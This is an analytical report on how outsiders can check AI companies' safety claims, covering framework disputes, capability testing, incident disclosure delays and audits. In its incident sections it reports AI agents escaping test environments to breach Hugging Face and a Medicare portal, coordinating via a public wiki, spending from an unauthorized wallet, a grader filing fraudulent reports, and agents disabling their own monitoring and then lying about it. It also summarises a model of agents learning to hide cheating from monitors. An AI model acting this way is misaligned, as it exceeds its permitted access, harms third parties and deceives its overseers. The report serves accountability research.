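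Some frameworks also measure risk relative to what competitors have released, so a company could lower its safeguards after a rival did and still comply. Zhu found that companies often weaken commitments without announcing it, so outsiders may check a release against an outdated promise.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having a "High" level of hacking ability under its framework. Within a week The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had released it without the safeguards that the framework required at that level to stop a model from deceiving or sabotaging its developer. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and its tests suggested that this one could not. The company said it was confident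 that it complied with the law, including SB 53.

The group could act within days because OpenAI had published both the rating and its reasons for leaving the safeguards out. But the two sides disagreed about what OpenAI had promised, so the facts alone couldn't settle whether it had broken its promise. If the framework had clearly required the safeguards whenever a model was rated "High" for hacking, OpenAI would have had a much weaker defense.

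A count of alleged breaches would be unfair to companies that make specific promises, because vague promises are harder to break. If a developer commits to testing every model for four named abilities, outsiders can see when it fails to do so, but a commitment to "appropriate" testing is almost impossible to break. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra rates the model "Critical" for hacking under the company's framework, so anyone can look up what OpenAI promised for such a model, though judging whether the safeguards are good enough is much harder.

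### Why claims of inability are harder to disprove

If a developer says its model scored 80% on a public test, outsiders know which test to run. A claim that the model can't give serious help with a biological weapon is harder to check. One clear example of the model giving such help would disprove it, but someone has to find a way to produce that example. If outsiders fail, the model may lack the ability, or their test may have been too weak to reveal it.

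ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much a weak test can hide. The foundation varied both the harness and how much Astra reasoned before each move.

| Amount of reasoning | Score with the standard harness | Score with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A tester who used only the standard harness with low reasoning would have concluded that Astra failed most of the puzzles, even though it could solve nearly all of them.

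OpenAI had run into this problem with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company was puzzled by the model's low scores, because the model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, and traced them to the test settings. A company has good reason to look for a better setup when a low score on a puzzle benchmark makes its product look bad, but much less reason to do so when a low score on a test for weapons knowledge makes its model look safe.

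A test that finds no dangerous ability is more reassuring if it would have been likely to detect one. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and a tester doesn't find it. If the test detects the ability 90% of the time when it is present, the chance that the model has it falls to 4%. If the test detects it only 30% of the time, the chance is still 23%.

Few outsiders can test rigorously for the most dangerous abilities. They would need experts in weapons as well as in AI, and they couldn't safely publish everything they found. Wang and colleagues also cite research finding that companies' policies discourage outside testing because researchers fear legal action.

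Outsiders are also limited to testing the version on sale, with its safeguards in place. In its launch announcement for Astra, OpenAI described a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Customers can't check the Sol figure because they can't switch off its safeguards. Astra's result is hard to check without the test, and "never" means little without the number of trials. If OpenAI ran 100 trials, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

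The version on sale may also be less capable than the one the company's staff can use. One of the figures OpenAI changed in September was Sol's score on a hacking benchmark, which rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI told Forlini that it might change the score back, because the higher one came from a level of reasoning that customers couldn't buy. An outsider who tested Sol as thoroughly as its commercial settings allowed could therefore have measured about half the score that was possible inside OpenAI.

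## Claims about incidents and internal practice: the record of AI companies

A company's account of its own incidents and internal decisions is much harder to check than a benchmark score. Outsiders can check it only if the incident left traces outside the company or someone inside provides evidence. The known cases took from a few hours to more than two years to come out. The best-documented is the "wiki incident" of 2026, which OpenAI knew about for weeks before two outside researchers found it.

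### The wiki incident

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was running web research exercises with AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. On May 24, some of the agents began writing to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They used it as a message board to share answers and tips on cheating. A moderator noticed in June and started deleting pages. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), visitors from OpenAI's network first browsed the site on June 21, and the editing stopped the next day.

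OpenAI did not tell the public. In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned AI researcher, found the messages while searching the web for signs of unauthorized agents. Nobody had tipped them off (Stan, 2026, *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*). About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and nearly all the edits came from a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses.

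The researchers published their findings on September 4. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) added details that could not be learned from the website. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with another breach. Four people said some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look into such activity more closely, but colleagues, including legal advisers, resisted. The company denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, and the dispute remains unresolved.

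OpenAI confirmed the incident on September 5. According to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), the company said that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment, meaning behavior that a model's developer did not intend. It said it had treated misalignment as a research question, to be described in system cards and similar publications, rather than as a security matter. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) noted that the company did not say in its statement when it had learned of the wiki activity.

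Published counts of the agents' messages differ. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits to the German wiki. Constantin's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026) put the number at roughly 18,000, and Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote of "nearly 20,000 posts" in a letter to OpenAI. According to SiliconANGLE's breakdown, which explains most of the difference, the researchers counted about 17,000 posts on the German wiki and about 18,000 on all the sites they had found by then. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that by September 10 volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a high school chemistry class. Much of this lacked independent confirmation, and the volunteers had not linked most of the new sites to any company.

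The incident became public 103 days after the first edit. If the visitors of June 21 were OpenAI staff who understood what they saw, the company had known for 75 days. The third interval, from a misleading statement to its exposure, is harder to measure. On August 26 OpenAI published a long account of the other breach, which mentioned "rare cases" of agents finding their own ways to collaborate during training but did not mention the wiki. "Rare" may be accurate as a share of all training runs, but few readers would have guessed that it included 17,000 messages on a public website. Stan describes the pattern as publishing categories of risk while withholding instances. On that reading, the August post was a half-truth that was exposed only nine days later. OpenAI says the wiki did not belong in that report because the two incidents were unrelated. If that is right, the omission was non-disclosure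 rather than a misleading statement.

Representative Greg Casar (2026) and fellow members of Congress had already asked OpenAI about other incidents in a letter on August 10. In its reply three weeks later, OpenAI acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote but did not describe or count them, an omission Casar complained about on September 2. A refusal to answer isn't a misrepresentation, but it does give the questioner reason to think there may be something to find.

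European officials may have known before the public did. On September 7 the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI, but would not say when. The EU AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe ones within two days. Those deadlines may not have applied, because the EU's code of practice was written for security breaches and serious harm, and a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category well. American law did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident.

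The wiki incident is only somewhat encouraging about what outsiders can find. The moderator saw the messages in June, more than two months before anyone explained them to the public. That spring, agents had also used one of OpenAI's internal servers as a message board, which no outside researcher could have found.

### Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal

The breach that occupied OpenAI that summer became public much faster because it had a victim. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates. Agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected the attack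 to its own models on July 20 and disclosed this the next day.

OpenAI's role therefore stayed hidden for ten days, and for only one day after the company recognized it. The second figure depends on what counts as the company knowing, and OpenAI could honestly give more than one date. In late May, one of its teams had observed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a security incident on July 5 did not understand the significance of this. Casar adds that security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, and that the tests continued both times. So some employees had part of the evidence almost two months before OpenAI announced anything, but apparently nobody put it together.

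Victims don't always notice a breach. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's November 2026 article *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By contrast, Hugging Face, a technology company, found its intruder within days.

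### OpenAI's disclosure standard and its published cases

On September 16, 2026, OpenAI released the six incident reports mentioned earlier and a standard for disclosing future incidents. Under the standard, as described in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer and have no fixed deadline. Employees who think an incident should be public can appeal to senior leaders if colleagues overrule them.

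The deadlines cover only the last part of the delay, because they don't limit how long a case can go unnoticed. Legal or security obligations can also postpone publication. The slowest track is generally for complex cases that involve third parties. The wiki incident involved a third party's website, so OpenAI could have put it on that track and met its own standard without publishing by any particular date.

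By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most happened in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. The four newest cases all happened in June, and OpenAI was unaware of three of them until August or September. In one, a model made an unauthorized payment on June 26 using a cryptocurrency wallet that testers had not given it, which OpenAI discovered in September. In another, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data without permission from a government website that OpenAI did not name.

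The cause of the delay matters when judging the company. Better monitoring would have led to earlier discovery, but once the company knew about an incident, only a different decision could have led to earlier disclosure. The wallet incident took at least two months to discover and another two to six weeks to publish. If the June visits mean what they seem to, the wiki incident took four weeks to discover, and OpenAI then stayed silent for eleven weeks.

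Sources disagree on the date of the earliest incident. Forlini dates it to January. Fried and Sabin date it to October, and describe one report that covers two occasions, in October and January, when models uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. That report came about eleven months after the earliest incident if the October date is right, and about eight months after it otherwise.

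More recent incidents have become public faster. On October 6 an automated grader, a model that scores other models' work, tried to submit fraudulent reports on what it had found. OpenAI published the case within ten days. On October 20 it described two more recent cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). OpenAI admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. These reports do not settle Casar's older allegation, made in a September letter, that someone or something had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests. At the time of the letter, OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied it.

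Readers also can't tell from the published list how many incidents it omits. Blumenthal's letter quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the research nonprofit METR, contains 44 cases from various sources in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, but it too includes only known cases.

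Outsiders could estimate how complete a company's list of incidents is by comparing it with what they find themselves. Suppose researchers independently discover ten incidents, and the company had already published four of them. The list then probably covers about 40% of the incidents that outsiders are able to find. This estimate would be rough with only ten discoveries, and it would reveal little about incidents that leave no trace outside the company. The method also works only if the company publishes first, because otherwise it could match the outsiders' list by adding each incident after they expose it.

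A company may also sincerely report fewer incidents than happened because its models have learned to hide them. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, models what happens when a developer penalizes the cheating that its monitor detects. Let d_O be the chance that the monitor catches open cheating, d_K the chance that it catches concealed cheating, and c the cost of concealment to the model (a different c from the detection likelihood), measured against a reward of 1. Concealed cheating then pays better than open cheating whenever

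d_O − d_K > c

Suppose a monitor used in training catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating. An agent then gains by concealing its cheating if doing so reduces its reward by less than 60%. As agents learn to conceal, the monitor flags fewer cases, and the developer may conclude that the problem is fixed. This is a theoretical result, and Hochberg notes that the Hugging Face incident does not show that such training had taught the agents to hide. But if it happened, no whistleblower could expose the developer's false claim, because nobody at the company would know it was false. Hochberg recommends that developers report incidents, their fixes and independent checks of those fixes to an outside body.

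### Older secrets at OpenAI

Three episodes from 2022 and 2023 left almost no traces outside OpenAI, and all of them took much longer to come out.

Early in 2023, a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and also told the board. They did not tell the public, on the grounds that the hacker had not stolen customer or partner information, and they did not tell the FBI because they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Cade Metz revealed the intrusion in The New York Times on July 4, 2024, about 15 months after the meeting. OpenAI had made no public statement that the intrusion contradicted, so this was non-disclosure rather than misrepresentation.

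Several hundred people could have revealed the hack, but it stayed secret for more than a year. If about 400 people knew, Grimes's method for conspiracies gives a leak rate of about 1,400 per million people per year. That is five times the rate for OpenAI's exit agreements, perhaps because talking about the hack did not put anyone's shares at direct risk.

The second episode concerns a promise OpenAI made in July 2023, when it set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged to give the team, over the next four years, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. On May 17, 2024, Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, explained on X why he had resigned, and wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Four days later, after OpenAI had dissolved the team, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing several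 people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests.

The charge became public about ten months after the pledge. It is difficult to say when the promise became false, or even whether it did, because the pledge covered four years and a company could start slowly and still keep it. Sam Altman replied to Leike that he was right that the company had "a lot more to do", but did not address the 20%. The charge is plausible, as several people made it and the team no longer exists. To settle it, OpenAI would have to publish how much computing power it had secured and how much the team received, which it has never done.

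The third episode concerns safety approvals and came to light through the dispute in which OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023. The board announced only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and he returned within days. In May 2024 Helen Toner, a former director, said on a podcast that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. The details followed in March 2025, when Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal that Altman had told directors in late 2022 that a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that the joint board had approved only one.

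Hagey also described evidence that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had collected for the directors. In one message, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said another model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need to go through the safety board. The company's top lawyer told her he had not said this. In October 2025 Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, and that most of the screenshots in it came from Murati. His testimony confirms that senior colleagues made the accusation at the time, but it is weaker evidence that the accusation was true, because he had relied largely on one person's material.

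OpenAI hired a law firm to investigate Altman's firing. According to the company's March 2024 summary, the firm concluded that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or security. This doesn't contradict Toner's account, because directors can lose trust in an executive who misinforms them about approvals even if they don't believe the product is dangerous. Gwern, a personal website that collects links on AI, lists a 2024 press report that the SEC was investigating whether OpenAI had misled investors.

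A director with the right to see documents could check the claim about the three approvals soon after hearing it. The public had to wait about 27 months for the same information, and might never have got it if the board had not fired Altman.

### Errors that companies corrected themselves

Companies sometimes expose their own false or incomplete accounts by publishing corrections. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organizations. Anthropic originally wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The original statement was false, but nothing suggests that the error was intentional.

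Anthropic and OpenAI have also both disclosed a more serious error in training. Developers monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and they try not to grade that reasoning during training, because a model that loses points for revealing its intentions may learn to hide them. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had exposed the reasoning to the grading process in about 8% of one phase of training. The error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. OpenAI published a similar admission on May 7. The earliest affected model was GPT-5.1, according to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a post on the community site Skool. OpenAI had released that model about six months before the admission. It reported no clear sign that the error had made its models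 harder to monitor.

In July 2026 OpenAI also revealed that it had paused internal use of a model after finding that the model kept trying to get past the limits of its environment. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had strengthened the safeguards before restoring access.

No outsider could have discovered any of these training errors or the paused deployment, so publishing them is evidence in the companies' favor. It's hard to say how strong that evidence is, because the published cases would look much the same whether a company disclosed every problem it found or disclosed only problems that it had already fixed and that made it look careful, while keeping quiet about worse ones.

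### Cases at Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

The press revealed at least one incident at Anthropic before the company did. On April 21, 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Claude Mythos Preview without authorization. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected organizations because of its hacking abilities. The group had gained access two weeks earlier, on the day Anthropic announced the model. The company said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor. It may not have known that its public account of who could use the model was wrong.

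Google's clearest case is a video from December 6, 2023, that seemed to show its new Gemini model talking with a person and reacting to live video. The next day, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson reported that Google had given the model still images and typed prompts. Google said in the video's description that it had shortened the answers, but not how staff had prompted the model, so the video misled by omission. Google defended the video by saying that the prompts and answers were real.

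xAI's best-known case lasted only hours. On May 14, 2025, its chatbot Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions on X. Users noticed the same day. xAI then explained that someone had made an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions and had got around the company's review process. The effect was public at once, but only xAI could say how the change had passed its review, and it did not name the person responsible.

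A case at Meta has no known starting date. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters published parts of an internal document that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, so a good number of people knew about them. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Horwitz asked about them.

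The other developers have fewer known cases than OpenAI, which accounts for ten of the 16 in the table below, but this is poor evidence that they behave better. The Hugging Face breach brought scrutiny to OpenAI, as Enron's collapse did to Arthur Andersen's clients. Researchers searched the web for traces of OpenAI's agents, legislators demanded records, and the company went through its old logs. Much of what they found dated from before the breach, and nobody has searched the other developers' records as thoroughly. Hochberg mentions that other developers have also disclosed comparable episodes.

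### How long the cases took to come out

The table lists the cases in the order they began. The two training errors are dated from the release of the first affected model mentioned above. "Non-disclosure" means that the company stayed silent, and that its silence did not clearly make any of its public statements false.

| Case | Type | Began | Became public | Lag from start | Lag after the company knew | How it came out, and the reply |
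|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: approvals for GPT-4 features | Unresolved allegation | Late 2022 | March 2025 | About 27 months | Disputed | Insiders and the press; a hired law firm found that safety concerns had not caused the firing |
| OpenAI: hacked staff forum | Non-disclosure | Early 2023 | July 2024 | At least 15 months | 15 months | Insiders and the press; no customer data stolen |
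| OpenAI: Superalignment's computing power | Unresolved allegation | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months | Unclear | Former staff and the press; Altman agreed there was more to do |
| Google: Gemini video | Misleading omission | December 6, 2023 | December 7, 2023 | 1 day | 1 day | A columnist; Google said the answers were real |
| xAI: Grok's instructions | Non-disclosure | May 14, 2025 | May 14, 2025 | Hours | Unclear | Users; xAI blamed an unauthorized change |
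| Meta: rules for chatbots | Non-disclosure | Unknown | August 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | A leaked document; Meta removed the passages |
| OpenAI: file uploads | Non-disclosure | October 2025 or January 2026 | September 2026 | 8 or 11 months | Unclear | OpenAI's own report |
| Anthropic: speed of an attack | False statement | November 13, 2025 | November 14, 2025 | 1 day | 1 day at most | Anthropic's own correction |
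| OpenAI: graded reasoning | Non-disclosure | November 2025 | May 2026 | 6 months | Unclear | OpenAI's own report |
| Anthropic: graded reasoning | Non-disclosure | February 2026 | April 2026 | 2 months | Unclear | Anthropic's own report |
| Anthropic: access to Mythos Preview | Non-disclosure | April 7, 2026 | April 21, 2026 | 2 weeks | Unclear | The press; Anthropic said it was investigating |
| OpenAI: wiki | Non-disclosure, arguably a misleading omission | May 24, 2026 | September 4, 2026 | 3.4 months | About 2.5 months | Outside researchers; OpenAI confirmed it |
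| OpenAI: Medicare portal | Non-disclosure | June 2026 | September 2026 at the earliest | About 3 months or more | Unclear | The government learned in September |
| OpenAI: cryptocurrency wallet | Non-disclosure | June 26, 2026 | Mid-October 2026 | 3.7 months | 2 to 6 weeks | OpenAI's own report |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Non-disclosure | July 11, 2026 | July 21, 2026 | 10 days | 1 day | The victim's announcement, then OpenAI's |
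| OpenAI: fraudulent grader | Non-disclosure | October 6, 2026 | By October 16, 2026 | 10 days at most | 10 days at most | OpenAI's own report |

In the 15 cases with a known start, exposure took between a few hours and about 27 months, with a median of about three months. In the cases where we can tell when the company knew, it stayed silent for between a day and 15 months.

The median mixes very different situations, so how each case came out is more informative. Four cases left traces that outsiders could see (Grok's answers, the Gemini video, the Hugging Face breach and the wiki), and all came out in less than four months. Companies disclosed six cases themselves, after lags from one day to eight or eleven months. Three came out only because current or former insiders revealed them: the approvals after 27 months, the hacked forum after 15 and the Superalignment team's computing power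 after ten. The unauthorized access to Mythos Preview also came out through the press, but outsiders took part in it and could talk about it.

No regulator or lawsuit was the first to expose any of these cases. The European Commission had a report on the wiki, but the public learned of the incident from researchers and journalists. One lawsuit later produced sworn testimony about the board dispute.

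The table contains only one plainly false public statement, and the company corrected it in a day. This doesn't show that AI companies rarely lie about internal matters, because the evidence that a statement is false is usually inside the company. That is why the two most serious accusations in the table remain unresolved years later. A company can also usually hide an incident without saying anything false, because outsiders don't know what to ask.

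### Why recent cases look faster

None of the cases in the table that began after January 2026 is known to have taken longer than about four months to come out, while the three insiders' cases from 2022 and 2023 took ten months or more. This difference doesn't show that exposure has sped up, because incidents from June 2026 that take more than six months to surface are not in the table yet.

To estimate the size of this effect, suppose that secrets about internal practice still have a median lag of 15 months, as in the three older cases, and that the chance of exposure stays constant over time. The hazard rate λ is then 0.69 divided by 1.25 years, or about 0.55 a year. Of the secrets that began six months ago and will eventually come out, only 24% have done so by now. The median lag among those exposed secrets is 2.8 months, although the true median is 15. This is close to the median in the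 table, so the recent record is compatible with no improvement in how quickly this kind of secret comes out.

Some of the change may still be real. OpenAI published the October 6 case within ten days under a standard that did not exist in the summer, and people outside the company now search for traces of agents. Both help mainly with incidents that the company chooses to report or that leave traces on the open web. Neither would have revealed the missing safety approvals or the computing power that the Superalignment team did not get. The 15-month median is uncertain because it rests on three cases, all at one company and all eventually exposed. If it holds, a secret of that kind that began in June 2026 and eventually comes out has an even chance of staying hidden until September 2027.

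## What audits and outside assessors detect

An auditor with access to a company's records can detect a misrepresentation even if no insider reports it. An outside auditor with the same right to documents as OpenAI's directors could have discovered that two of the claimed safety approvals were missing. It is less certain that the auditor would have told anyone, because companies usually choose their auditors and often pay them. The best evidence on how much these arrangements affect what auditors report comes from factories in India.

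### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and send the results to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether these auditors reported truthfully. Regulators, auditors and plants all said beforehand that the system produced unreliable information. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the cost of taking and analyzing the samples, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

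The experiment covered all 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that needed such an audit, most of them textile factories. The researchers changed four things over two years for 233 of these plants, chosen at random. They assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly. Engineers from independent colleges remeasured a random fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings came close to the engineers'. The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

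Late in the second year, the engineers also checked a sample of those 240 plants, without warning the auditors that they might. For airborne particles, the auditors reported only 7% of plants above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors reported 73% of plants just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), but the engineers found only 19% in that range. The auditors seem to have invented readings that were low enough to be legal but not low enough to look suspicious.

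The table covers all the pollutants. Its last row follows from the two above it, assuming auditors rarely reported violations that didn't exist.

| | Plants that chose and paid their auditor | Plants under the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that really exceeded the limit | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as legal | 28.8% | 5.4% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported | About 35% | About 86% |

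The reform thus cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the reform, so the change did not come from attracting more honest auditors. Pollution at these plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest ones. Plant owners had good reason to worry about accurate reports, since the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten in the year before the study.

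Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed or whether changing who pays would be enough. They found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. They also argue that the parts depend on one another, because a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if there were no rechecks, and auditors would still gain from a reputation for leniency if they weren't randomly assigned.

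Credit ratings allow a closer test of whether payment affects an assessor's judgment. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia (2011) of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake. Any other differences between the agencies would not easily explain that pattern. Duflo and colleagues also cite Griffin and Tang (2011), who studied two teams within a single agency. The team that monitored existing ratings of complex debt securities was more accurate than the team closer to the business side. Commercial interests can therefore affect assessments even within one organization.

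The Gujarat auditors reported to the regulator and the plant, so the 86% is a detection rate, not an exposure rate. Measuring pollution is also easier than judging an AI company's safety work, because two honest engineers with the same instruments will get similar readings.

### What an auditor of an AI company would need to see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts check developers' safety and security claims against non-public evidence. Auditors would interview staff and examine how models work internally and how the company trains them, allocates computing power and records decisions. Such an auditor could have settled some of the open disputes at OpenAI, for example by using figures on computing power to check whether the Superalignment team ever got close to its promised 20%.

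The paper grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The last column of the table gives illustrations, except for the top level, where the paper itself states what the auditor could rule out.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What a company might still get away with |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, mostly about one system | Leaving a bad result out of the files it hands over |
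| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less of the company's word, with a view of the company as a whole | Forging a record that the auditor cannot compare with anything else |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across the company's systems and procedures | An elaborate deception that keeps several kinds of evidence consistent |
| AAL-4 | As little as possible on trust | No material deception |

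In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level in existing practice. They recommended it for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The two higher levels are not yet technically or organizationally feasible. An audit today can therefore catch careless or selective reporting and many lies, but it can't rule out determined fraud.

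Audits of AI also go out of date quickly. A company can change a model, the software around it or its safeguards, and a finding that was accurate when written may mislead readers within days or weeks. The paper therefore recommends that findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when these no longer hold. It also recommends that auditors disclose financial ties and that companies stop seeking out auditors likely to favor them. Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that carry out audits, so they have a stake in the proposal, but they also call for a body that would supervise auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

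### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a team from METR had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace.

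A month later, OpenAI announced its own agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). They cover METR, Apollo Research (a safety lab known for its tests of deceptive behavior), Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems), and Goodfire (a startup that studies the inner workings of models).

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
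| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | The assessors publish independently |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

OpenAI can also ask the assessors to delay publication. Anthropic works with two other evaluators, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish.

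METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units in which developers sell use of their models. METR used them mostly to analyze data.

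A company that has no veto over an assessment can still withhold much of the evidence by redacting it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from this study, and it redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the missing information could help other developers advance faster.

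METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what was left out. But they can't judge whether METR drew the right conclusion from the hidden evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

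A committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions on November 27. Anthropic replied a week later in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), declining to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White wrote, calling it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

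Redactions can be less extensive. Earlier in 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would escape their developers' control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The difference may be due to the subject matter, since information about research speed is more useful to a competitor than most information about safeguards.

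### Where assessors disagreed with developers

The most revealing disagreement was over the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which METR could also read in its private version. The public version acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

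The public sentence may well have been true, but it left out how close the estimate was and how unsure the company was about it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out on November 5, two to three months after the report. Without an assessor who had read both versions, the difference would probably have stayed hidden until someone leaked the private one. Anthropic also deserves some credit, because it gave METR the private version with details it could have redacted.

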